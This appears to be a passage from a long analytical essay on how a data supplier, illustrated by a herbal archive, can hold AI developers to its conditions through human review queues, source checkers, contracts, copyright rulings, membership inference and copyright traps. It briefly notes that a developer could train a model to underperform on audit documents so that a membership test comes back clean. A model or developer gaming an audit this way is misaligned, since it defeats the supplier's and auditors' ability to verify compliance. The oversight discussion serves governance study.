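Time pressure seems to affect the size of errors more than their number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave pathology experts AI advice on 560 estimates of the share of tumor cells in tissue. In 38 cases, about 7 percent, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share exceeded a threshold. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong one. The 7 percent rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. These figures are descriptive and come from few reversals, so they can't rule out a modest effect of time pressure on the rate.

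The archive's reviewer has the advantage of knowing the remedies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, the participants were experts doing their own kind of work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The difference in participants is a fair objection to much of the research, though the primary care doctors were also doing their own kind of work. Experience helped radiologists in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*). When the supposed AI suggested a wrong rating for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

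Reviewers also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82 percent of errors with wrong digits and 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply the rules of the task, even though the rules were always on the same screen as the table.

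A wrong number of cups resembles the first kind of error. A missing warning about children may be harder to spot than any of those errors. *For the record* notes that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognize what isn't there.

Beck and colleagues also tested a small bonus for the most accurate workers, which had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Workers reported fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for each one. A review screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for rejections would discourage rejections in the same way.

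Seeing a mistake may make reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of acceptable answers between errors would probably be less likely than either group to resolve the next one.

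The detector's false alarms put her in that position. Suppose 5 percent of the 10,000 dose answers are wrong. Of those 500 wrong answers, the detector sends 475 to the review queue, where they make up one answer in 230. If the reviewers catch 35 percent of them, the highest rate the doctors achieved on any one error, they stop 166 and approve 309. Those 309 and the 25 that the detector missed reach patients, for a total of 334 wrong answers.

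Even 35 percent may be optimistic, because more than one in five of the drafts the doctors reviewed contained an error. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a well-established finding that people, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss targets far more often when targets are rare. The effect has proved hard to reduce. One remedy is the probe trials in the paper's title, which add extra known targets to the real cases. The archive could also use the share of planted errors that reviewers catch as evidence that the review is more than a formality.

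### What useful review requires

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes formal sign-off from review in which someone examines the evidence. It reports repeated warnings that such review turns into formal sign-off when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent. To prevent this, it recommends giving reviewers the evidence, source citations, a measure of uncertainty and clear criteria. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. The archive's reviewer should therefore see the relevant document beside the answer, so the system must search for that document even if the model answered from memory.

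The operator could also focus on the parts that software handles badly. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) used a language model to extract data from ultrasound reports. The model extracted 97.3 percent of dates and 92.7 percent of numbers correctly, but only 77.3 percent of categories, which often depended on negation or clinical intent. The paper proposes checking the reliable fields automatically and requiring human review for the rest. For the archive, software could check the number of cups against the document, while she judges whether the answer conveys who must not drink the tea.

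Careful review can take enough time to cancel the benefit of having AI write the answer. Dartmouth researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies from scratch (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). In live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. The edits suggest that clinicians were reading the drafts, which is encouraging, but a clinic answers far fewer questions than a chatbot with millions of users.

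### Comparing an answer with the source text

Software can do some of this checking before a person sees the answer. A typical checker splits the answer into separate claims, finds the passages relevant to each, and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. For the archive, a second check should take each warning in the document and test whether the answer includes it. The first check alone would pass "willow-bark tea is a traditional remedy for aching joints" with no warning attached, because every word of it is in the archive.

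Such checkers can be useful. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that an AI judge's ratings of answers to questions from surgical patients closely approximated physicians' ratings. It also warns that one AI may share another's errors. If the checker and the model it checks both learned from the same health blogs that children can drink the tea, a checker relying on what it learned will approve the mistake. Access to the archive's document gives the checker evidence that doesn't depend on either model's training.

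*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much depends on that access. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written summaries of company finances for errors that the experimenters had inserted. The figures came from reports filed after the models' training data ended, so the reviewer couldn't rely on memory and had to look up individual lines. With one lookup per summary, it chose the faulty line 32 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a random choice, and caught about a third of the errors. More lookups caught more errors, with diminishing returns. The archive's case should be easier if the operator still has the document, because an answer about one remedy is short enough to compare with the whole document.

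If an archive withdraws its documents and makes the operator delete every copy, the operator can no longer compare answers with them, although the model may still retain parts of them. The operator could keep *hashes*, codes computed from short runs of words, and use them to recognize exact copies without storing readable text. This check would miss a paraphrase, because its codes would be different. The archive might therefore do better to let the operator keep one locked copy, used only for checking, until the operator has replaced the model.

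### When someone else runs the model

Detectors, review queues and source checks are separate programs that an operator runs around the model. A developer who releases the weights for download does not release these programs with them. Anyone with a suitable computer can then ask the model what dose of willow bark to take, without the query reaching the archive's reviewer.

Training the model to withhold herbal doses would put a kind of check into the weights, but Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes such internal controls. He finds that even the measures already in commercial use are adequate only if the user has limited skill and the company running the model cooperates. That company is often not the developer. If a health app sends its users' questions to a developer's model over the internet, the developer can still hold an answer on its own servers. If the app's maker runs downloaded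 weights, the archive depends on a firm it has never dealt with.

The developer may not know that the app exists. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers of downloadable models often have no practical way to monitor how others use them, or to detect or remedy misuse. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, they found that only 21.2 percent had documentation that referred to an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model. An archive that insists on human review would therefore need developers to keep its documents out of any model whose weights they plan to release.

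## Binding the developer by contract and law

Expert modules, lookup and review queues only help a supplier if the developer chooses to use them. The strongest case for contract and law starts from this dependence. Obligations bind people and companies, so the model itself doesn't have to honor anything. Medical records in a filing cabinet stay fairly private because a clerk who leaks them can lose her job, not because of anything the cabinet does. On this view, the herbal archive needs a developer who would lose more by breaking its conditions than by keeping them.

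Holding the developer to a result also lets it choose the method. If the developer owes the archive money for every unapproved answer about a dose, it can pick whichever method is most reliable for the cost, or leave out the archive's documents. The archive doesn't have to understand the method.

A contract can regulate almost anything the two parties agree on, including facts and trained models, but it binds only those who sign it. Copyright also binds people who signed nothing, but it mainly restricts copying. For example, it protects the wording of a remedy but not the remedy itself.

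### The NIH rule on genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has one of the clearest contractual rules on trained models. Researchers must apply for access to its large collections of human genomic data, and their agreement forbids them to share the data, or anything NIH classes as a "data derivative", with anyone NIH has not approved.

NIH classifies generative models trained on controlled-access human genomic data, including their weights, as data derivatives (*Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, 28 March 2025). Researchers may train such models if NIH approves the use. They may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep them after the project closes, though they can ask to renew a project that is about to expire. Pasting controlled data into a public chatbot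 also breaks the agreement.

NIH explained two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), that it had imposed the restrictions because generative models may memorize their training data and leak it to users. The agency described the restrictions as a temporary pause and asked for advice on techniques to prevent leaks.

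The rule covers the whole model because nobody can identify the weights that hold a participant's genome. A narrower rule would require the researcher to separate the genomic data from the rest of what the model learned, or to prove that it had been removed, and given the technical limits of removal, neither may be possible. Under the existing rule, NIH only needs to know whether a project used the data, which it can check in its access records, and the researcher only needs to delete a file. Some of the deleted models will have memorized nothing, but NIH has good reason to prefer that mistake to leaving a model that leaks a genome, because a leaked genome can't be recalled.

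The same rule would be far out of proportion for the herbal archive. Its documents make up about one token in four million, yet a developer who accepted NIH's terms would have to delete an entire commercial model when the agreement ended. NIH can insist on deletion because researchers can't easily get comparable data elsewhere and a model built for one project is much easier to give up than a commercial chatbot.

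In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, from genomes to precise locations (NIH, 2025). It also proposed changes to its genomic data policy but promised to keep that policy's core principles. The proposed requirements contain no separate rule for generative models. The comment period ended on 18 March 2026, and the agency released the responses in April as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (NIH, 2026). No final policy seems to have followed, so the interim rule of March 2025 apparently still applies.

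The proposal discusses a less wasteful arrangement for a different kind of tool, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a user's genetic data by comparing it with a panel of other people's genomes. Users benefit from the controlled genomes without receiving them. NIH already permits a few such servers, including one where users upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the operator deletes the uploads after seven days. The agency asked whether approved researchers should be able to run their own, if NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the servers. A generative model on a similar server could be kept after its project ends, although the operator would still have to stop users from extracting genomes by querying it.

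### From preference signals to enforcement

NIH can withhold its data until a researcher signs an agreement, but a photographer whose pictures are already on the open web has no such leverage. Creative Commons first tried to help creators like her with CC signals, which it introduced in June 2025. These were preferences that creators could attach to their work to tell AI developers how they wanted it used. Creative Commons hoped developers would follow them out of goodwill and shared norms.

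By December 2025 Creative Commons was working with the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, on ways to give the signals some legal enforceability. It was also adding to RSL, a standard for machine-readable licence terms, a signal for asking developers to give something back to the commons as a whole.

In April 2026, Creative Commons' *Update on CC Signals* reported consistent feedback from its community that preference signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". The organization accepted the criticism and no longer limits the project to expressing preferences, though it still wants to give creators a say.

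Creative Commons gives two reasons for not adding an AI clause to its existing licences. First, the licences cover only copyright and related rights, and they don't allow restrictions beyond those rights, so that people can rely on the standard terms. Second, some of its licensors regard any attempt to control AI uses outside copyright as a betrayal of the open movement, while others think it essential. The organization adds that many developers read a Creative Commons licence as permission to train, a reading that follows from how broad the licences are.

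The feedback seems right about large developers that collect text from millions of sites, because they have no continuing relationship with most suppliers and little to lose by ignoring any one of them. Parties are more likely to follow a norm when they keep dealing with each other, as museums and communities do with TK Labels.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright could bind developers who never signed a contract. If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, the copyright holder can control who copies and distributes the model. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contain such copies.

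In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after finding that ChatGPT would reproduce its members' lyrics. The suit covered the lyrics of nine songs, including the hit "Atemlos". The court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on 11 November 2025 (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It held that the model's weights contain the lyrics because the model can reproduce them, even though people can perceive the words only by using the chatbot. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that the model only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer.

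GEMA proved its case without seeing OpenAI's training data. It used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the original lyrics. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the judges concluded that the songs were too long and complex for the similarity to be a coincidence.

EU law has an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. The Munich judges accepted that it covers the copies a developer makes while assembling its training data, but held that it doesn't cover copies that end up inside the model. They also held OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT reproduced, because simple prompts had produced the lyrics. A user who deliberately provoked the output might have been responsible instead.

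The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, arguing that the model was an "infringing copy" under UK law. The High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it was a copy. The court rejected the claim because, according to The Decoder's summary, the model's weights hold learned patterns and features and neither contain nor reproduce the photographs.

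The two courts disagree on principle, but they also had different evidence. GEMA showed the judges that the model had output nine texts. Getty's argument about the weights didn't depend on Stable Diffusion reproducing particular photographs. A judge could consistently hold that a model contains "Atemlos", which it can reproduce, but doesn't contain a photograph that slightly changed how it generates sunsets.

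The Munich court went further in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files. Both formats discard detail and store numbers that software uses to rebuild an approximate version, but people still regard the files as copies. The comparison works well for songs the model can reproduce but badly for most training documents, because a JPEG file always decodes to its picture, while there may be no prompt that makes the model reproduce the archive's page on willow bark.

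The judges in the Suno case also dealt with training that took place in the United States. The claim in London had partly failed because the training took place abroad, but The Freelance explains that German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany. The court then applied the American doctrine of fair use, in 30 pages of analysis. It found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had got around YouTube's restrictions on downloading.

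None of these rulings is final. The German music site laut.de reported on 31 July 2026, in *KI-Urteil*, that the OpenAI judgment was under appeal and that the Suno judgment could still change. In November 2026, Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### The first case at the EU's highest court

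The Munich judges expected the Court of Justice of the European Union to clarify the law in a Hungarian case, but its ruling may not settle the question about weights. The publisher Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini's use of its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court's judges are now deliberating and don't have to follow his opinion.

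Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. If the judges agree, they will leave the dispute over training for another case. He added, for completeness, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. This view is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's narrow reading of the exception.

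Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains that under Szpunar's reading of the exception, developers may not use obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and must respect a machine-readable objection from the rights holder. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may collect from a website, as such an objection. Unlike the original CC signals, a preference signal of this kind has legal force. But it only lets suppliers refuse, so a supplier who wants to allow use in exchange for credit has to object first and then negotiate a contract.

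Szpunar's main concern was articles that Gemini looks up when a user asks a question. He proposed that an answer may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot gained unlawful access to the article, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. The facts in an article remain free to reuse. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would also hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has no credible and effective measures against it.

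Like Company's example shows what can go wrong for a supplier who wants faithful representation. One of its sites reported that a singer, Kozsó, hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that when a user asked Gemini for a summary, it added critics who worried about the dolphins and a special pool measuring 25 by 15 by 5 metres, with a stated volume of 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

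An archive with a condition of faithful representation would call this a flagrant breach. Yet Szpunar thought the example probably didn't infringe the publisher's right, which protects the wording of the article. Invented details take an answer further from that wording, so they do little to support a claim of copying. In Munich, too, the only part of GEMA's claim that failed was its argument that putting songwriters' names on altered lyrics violated their personality rights. Copyright and the related right for publishers seem badly suited to enforcing faithfulness, which a contract could require directly.

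### What follows for a supplier's conditions

If the Munich view prevails, a condition on copying a source can also apply to a model trained on it. Someone who copies or distributes the weights also copies the work, so they need the rights holder's permission, which can be conditional on credit or an end date. The condition would bind even a firm that downloads the weights and has never dealt with the supplier, although a developer can easily lose the licence terms before the firm sees them.

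But the Munich reasoning covers only works that the model can reproduce. The songs in these cases are famous, and their lyrics probably appeared many times in the training data. If an archive's documents appeared only once, and the model can only paraphrase a remedy from them, the archive would have trouble showing that the weights contain its text. The ruling probably wouldn't cover most of its 2,000 documents.

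If the London view prevails, finished weights carry no such conditions. The supplier can still object to the copies made during training, but only if the developer made them within a court's jurisdiction and no exception applies. Once training is over, anyone may distribute the model without following the licence. Creative Commons licences bind only where copyright applies, so little in them would remain enforceable.

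A well-drafted contract can restrict a model whether or not its weights contain a copy of the training data. NIH's agreement covers models derived from its data, so NIH never had to decide whether weights contain a genome. Te Hiku Media's licence uses similar language. An archive that can still refuse access should therefore explicitly include models in its agreement and require the developer to impose the same terms on anyone who receives the weights. Szpunar (2026) writes in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's wider implications.

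### Detecting a source from outside

A supplier can enforce a right against the developer only if it learns of a breach. GEMA could find its lyrics by prompting for them, but the archive can't expect the model to reproduce an interview that appeared once in its training data. A more sensitive method, *membership inference*, uses a model's behavior to test whether a given item was in that data.

The simplest test of whether a text was in the training data uses the model's loss on that text. A model usually predicts text it trained on slightly better than comparable new text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. In the toy model, training on the encyclopedia alone gives "pain" a probability of 62 percent and a loss of 0.47. Adding the archive raises the probability to 71 percent and lowers the loss to 0.35. A tester who sees only the loss of 0.35 can't tell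 whether the archive's document lowered it or the sentence was easy to predict anyway.

Stronger tests deal with this by training reference models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. These tests require a lot of computation and a good guess about the rest of the training data. Both kinds of test also require the probabilities the model gives to each word, which many commercial services don't reveal.

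Researchers often score membership inference tests by how often they rank a training document above one the model never saw. Guessing scores 50 percent. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that existing tests barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to huge datasets that models train on only a few times, and to the difficulty of telling texts in the data from texts that merely resemble them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used reference models, which take more computation, and still scored below 70 percent in practical settings. A test with that score ranks at least three in ten pairs incorrectly, which is far too many to justify accusing a company of training on a particular document.

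*Dataset inference* combines weak evidence from many documents. Suppose the archive compares the losses of its 2,000 documents with those of 2,000 similar documents it never published. Let the average difference be 0.1 standard deviations. On single documents, this would give a score of about 53 percent, which is almost useless. But the uncertainty of an average shrinks as the number of documents grows:

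z = 0.1 × √(2,000 / 2) ≈ 3.2

A gap of 3.2 standard errors or more would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined many membership tests in roughly this way. It distinguished training data from held-out data for different parts of a large public collection, with no false positives. However, its threshold was a p-value of 0.1, which permits a false positive in one test out of ten.

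The calculation is reliable only if the held-back documents are comparable to the published ones. If the archive published its older interviews and kept back the recent ones, the older ones may have a lower loss because they use more familiar words. A difference in style of 0.1 standard deviations would produce the same z of 3.2 even if the developer had never used the archive. To rule this out, the archive has to choose at random which documents to hold back before it publishes anything. Few suppliers will have done this, and one that wants all its material to be available may be unwilling to.

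### Markers planted in advance

A supplier can avoid the problem of comparison documents by planting something random in its own material, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to detect copying. The archive could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one at random, and place it in its published documents. It would later measure the model's loss on all 1,000. If the developer never trained on the documents, the planted string has one chance in 1,000 of having the lowest loss, so the archive knows its false alarm rate exactly without knowing anything about the developer's data.

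It is difficult to get the model to remember the string. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sequences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. Existing tests couldn't detect medium-length sequences even after 100 repetitions. Sequences of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times gave a score of 75 percent. The herbal archive would have to put a paragraph of nonsense into half its documents, and a developer who routinely deletes repeated passages would remove it without looking for traps.

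Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) proposed a less conspicuous marker in *STAMP Your Content*. The supplier prepares several wordings of each document, publishes one and keeps the others secret. A model trained on the published wordings should assign them slightly higher probability than the secret ones. In a simplified version, the supplier prepares two wordings of each document and tosses a coin to choose which to publish. A model that did not train on the archive's 2,000 documents should assign the published wording the higher probability in about 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 22. A count of 1,060 or more would occur by chance about 0.4 percent of the time.

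In the researchers' tests, the method detected material that made up less than 0.001 percent of the training tokens. The archive's share is around 0.000025 percent, so its evidence might be much weaker. The archive must also have planted the marker before the developer collected the documents. And a publisher like NICE, which forbids others to reword its recommendations, is unlikely to want to publish randomly chosen wordings of them.

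### Evidence of use and evidence of a breach

These tests suit someone who forbade training altogether, because any use is then a breach. The herbal archive permitted training, so a test showing that the developer used its documents only confirms what both parties agreed to. The archive wants to know whether answers credit it, include its warnings and are held for its reviewer, and the model's loss on a document is not evidence of any of these.

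Withdrawal is the one condition on which membership tests have some bearing, and there they can reveal a breach much better than they can confirm compliance. Suppose the archive thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer ignored its notice. It uses a test that catches 40 percent of such cases and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the developer ignored the notice is

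(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 13 percent

So a clean result lowers the archive's suspicion only from 20 to 13 percent. A positive result would raise it to about 91 percent, but that figure is only as reliable as the assumed false alarm rate. A developer can also train a model to do badly on the documents in the test, which would produce a clean result without removing them.

Other breaches are easier to see. If the contract requires review of every herbal dose answer, the archive can send test questions, and each immediate answer is a breach. If the contract covers only answers that draw on the archive, an immediate answer doesn't prove a breach, since the dose may have come from an encyclopedia. A broad condition is therefore much easier to enforce. Anyone who has the document can also spot an answer that names the archive but omits its warning.

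### Audits, disclosure and records

Defenders of the legal approach can reply that suppliers shouldn't have to infer from outside the company what a developer trained on. Tax authorities require companies to provide accounts and inspect them, rather than estimating income from the size of their offices. Similarly, a developer knows which files it trained on, or could easily keep records of them, and the supplier can demand those records by contract or ask a court to order their disclosure.

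Courts have begun to do this. Meese reports that the Munich judges ordered OpenAI to disclose how far it had used the nine lyrics and how much revenue it had earned from them. If OpenAI disobeys the order to stop reproducing the lyrics, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *KI-Urteil* notes that Suno admitted in court that it had used "Forever Young" while developing its model, so no membership test was needed to establish this. But GEMA is a large organization that could afford to sample ChatGPT and sue, whereas a rural archive would probably need a similar organization to act for it.

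Public disclosure duties require less work from the supplier but also give it less information. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar points to the EU's AI Act as a way for rights holders to check that developers respected their objections. The Act requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's 2025 template for the summary calls for most providers to list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, ranked by volume. A national newspaper would probably be on that list, but a site with 2,000 documents might not be. Even a complete list would show only that the developer used a source.

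To check whether its conditions were met, the archive needs records of what the developer did. For withdrawal, these would be a list of the files in each training run, a hash of each file, and the saved weights the developer started from. For review, they would be the log of held answers and approvals, and for credit, the log of retrieved passages or active modules. Developers won't show all these records to every supplier, because that would expose trade secrets and other suppliers' material. An independent auditor could inspect the records and report only whether the developer had kept the archive's conditions.

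The auditor shouldn't rely on the file list alone, since a developer that ignored a withdrawal could leave the withdrawn files off it. One way to check the list is to rerun a few short stretches of training on the listed files, starting from saved weights, and see whether the results match the next saved copy. Small numerical differences between runs are normal, so one missing document might escape notice, but a large missing collection would be harder to hide.

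Audits also make smaller penalties effective. Leaving aside reputation, a developer gains by breaking a condition whenever the money it saves exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the archive's reviewer costs $100,000 a year and the chance of getting caught is one in 20, only a penalty above $2 million deters the breach. A small developer couldn't pay that much, and courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to the supplier's interest. If an annual audit raises the chance to one in two, a penalty just above $200,000 is enough.

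NIH approves each user and can end a researcher's access, but even it has had trouble checking compliance. In its December 2025 proposal, NIH cites a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it monitor researchers' compliance with its rules on genomic data "proactively and comprehensively". Even deleting a model at the end of a project, one of the simplest duties a supplier could impose, requires someone to check that the researcher kept no copy.

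Some records exist only if the developer built its system to produce them. An auditor who can read a standard model's training list, weights and every conversation still can't tell which answers about doses drew on the archive. A court could fine the developer for answering without approval, but it would lack the same evidence. Contracts and laws can give a developer reason to use lookup, separate modules or a broad review rule, which produce records of compliance, or to leave out the archive's documents.

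## When several sources teach the same thing

An auditor with unlimited computing power could retrain the model on any selection of its sources and find out how every answer depends on the training data, but she would still have to decide what a source's "share" in an answer means. She might be unable to tell whether the dose of willow-bark tea came from the herbal archive, because an encyclopedia, a health website and two blogs give the same dose. Defenders of attribution treat a source's share as a quantity that better methods will measure more accurately. OpenMined doubts that anyone can recover it once training has added the sources together.

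### Five sources and one dose

Say that five sources, including the archive, state the same dose, and that the model gives this dose if it trained on at least one of them. Write v(S) for the result of training on a set S of these sources, with 1 if the model gives the dose and 0 if it doesn't. The leave-one-out effect of the archive is then

v(all five) − v(the other four) = 1 − 1 = 0

The same is true of the other four sources. Each of them scores zero, although removing all five would remove the dose.

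A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the sources could join. The archive adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins later. It comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 24/120, or one fifth.

Under a third rule, the archive is fully responsible for the answer as long as it states the dose and was in the training data. Each of the five sources then scores 1, so the scores add up to five.

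If the archive requires human review only for dose answers that draw on it, these measures give different results. By the leave-one-out effect, the condition never applies to this dose, so the dose would reach patients unreviewed even if all five suppliers had required review. By presence, the condition always applies, and the dose would need five approvals if all five suppliers had the same condition.

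By the Shapley value, the archive is responsible for one fifth of the answer. Approval can't be divided into fifths, so the contract would need a threshold for when the condition applies. With a threshold of 10 percent, the condition applies at first. If six more websites copy the dose, the archive's share falls to one eleventh and the condition stops applying, even though neither the archive's documents nor the model's answer has changed.

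The Shapley value is better suited to dividing money, but it depends on what counts as one source. If only the archive and the encyclopedia state the dose, each gets half. If the encyclopedia's publisher puts its article on four websites and registers them separately, the publisher gets four-fifths. The Shapley value also conceals how much the model needed the archive:

| Measure for the archive | Model needs any one source | Model needs any three | Model needs all five |
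|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real training is more gradual. In the toy model, five documents with the same sentence raise the probability of "pain" from 50 to 83 percent. Leaving one out lowers it to 80 percent, a leave-one-out effect of 3 percentage points. One document alone raises the probability by 12 points, and each document's Shapley value is a fifth of the total rise, about 7 points.

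Each of these numbers is correct and well defined, but a contract worded only as "draws on the archive" doesn't specify which one applies. One shortcut is to send the reviewer only the dose answers that change when the archive's module is off. This relies on the leave-one-out effect, so it would release without review every dose that another source also supplies.

### Patterns that survive removal

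The example assumes that knowledge comes from documents that state it. Researchers have tested this assumption by removing such documents and retraining. For grammar, they found that a model can also learn a pattern from text that never contains it.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" precedes a plural. They trained small models on 100 million words, with and without the 2,448 examples they had detected. To pass a test item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions, which would happen by chance 6.25 percent of the time. Models that had seen the examples passed 70 percent of the items, and models that hadn't passed 47 percent. The models that hadn't seen the examples seem to have learned the pattern partly from related phrases such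 as "a few days is all we need", because removing those from the training data as well made the models assign lower probability to the unseen phrases.

Patil and colleagues (2024) removed the direct examples of 15 grammatical phenomena, one phenomenon at a time, and generally found modest effects. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which describes the same method, concludes that memorization alone can't explain the models' success. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), the effects were also limited and varied with the construction and the type of model. Removing direct examples sometimes seemed to help.

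Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the text that models learn from instead. For each of the same 15 phenomena, they used influence scores to pick the 60,000 most helpful sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, about 2.5 percent of their Wikipedia text. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, the indirect sentences also mattered more than an equal number of direct ones. A supplier's material can therefore help teach a model a pattern that the material does not contain, and searching for the pattern would not find that supplier.

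Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, got a contrary result by adding text rather than removing it. They inserted made-up words into 16 million words of Wikipedia and tested what a small model had learned about them. In about half of the seven grammatical phenomena tested, the model failed to learn from sentences with the same structure but different words, even after 100 repetitions. For example, it didn't learn from sentences like "[made-up name] is painting herself" to prefer "has devoted herself" to "has devoted himself" for the same name. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped.

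Sindlinger and colleagues found that their larger models mostly fell to chance when direct examples were missing, and they ask whether leftover word combinations explain some of the earlier successes. The experiments also differ in how much related text the model could learn from. Ordinary text contains thousands of examples related to a grammatical pattern, while a made-up word appears only where the researchers put it. A plant that only the archive describes is probably more like the made-up word.

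### Facts that survive removal

Removing the documents that mention both names in a fact, such as Paris and France, may not stop a model from learning it. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History* with models of 1 and 7 billion weights. They took saved copies from early in training, replaced such documents in the next stretch of text, and repeated the training on that stretch. Accuracy on facts the model had originally learned there fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Some of the surviving knowledge may have come from earlier text, which they left unchanged. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model didn't learn the facts, but this meant replacing 17 to 44 percent of the documents.

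In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) filtered a whole Persian dataset before using it to further train an English model. They then tested the model in Persian on 500 facts, each with four plausible wrong answers.

| Persian training text | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both names | 40.0% |
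| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| A similar amount of text removed at random | 47.2% |
| No Persian training | 26.0% |

The random removal shows that the loss came from the missing facts rather than from having less text. Oji and colleagues suspect that removing only sentences with both names fell short because a document can name the person in one sentence and her birthplace in the next.

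Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organizations throughout the training text with labels like PERSON184. Their detector missed 10 to 13 percent of the names, but a model with 3 billion weights trained on this text still scored only 3.8 percent on a test of remembered facts, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary training. When the models were given a text containing the answer, the one trained with labels scored 49.8 percent and the ordinary one 46.8 percent. This is encouraging for developers who want to keep facts outside the model and look them up.

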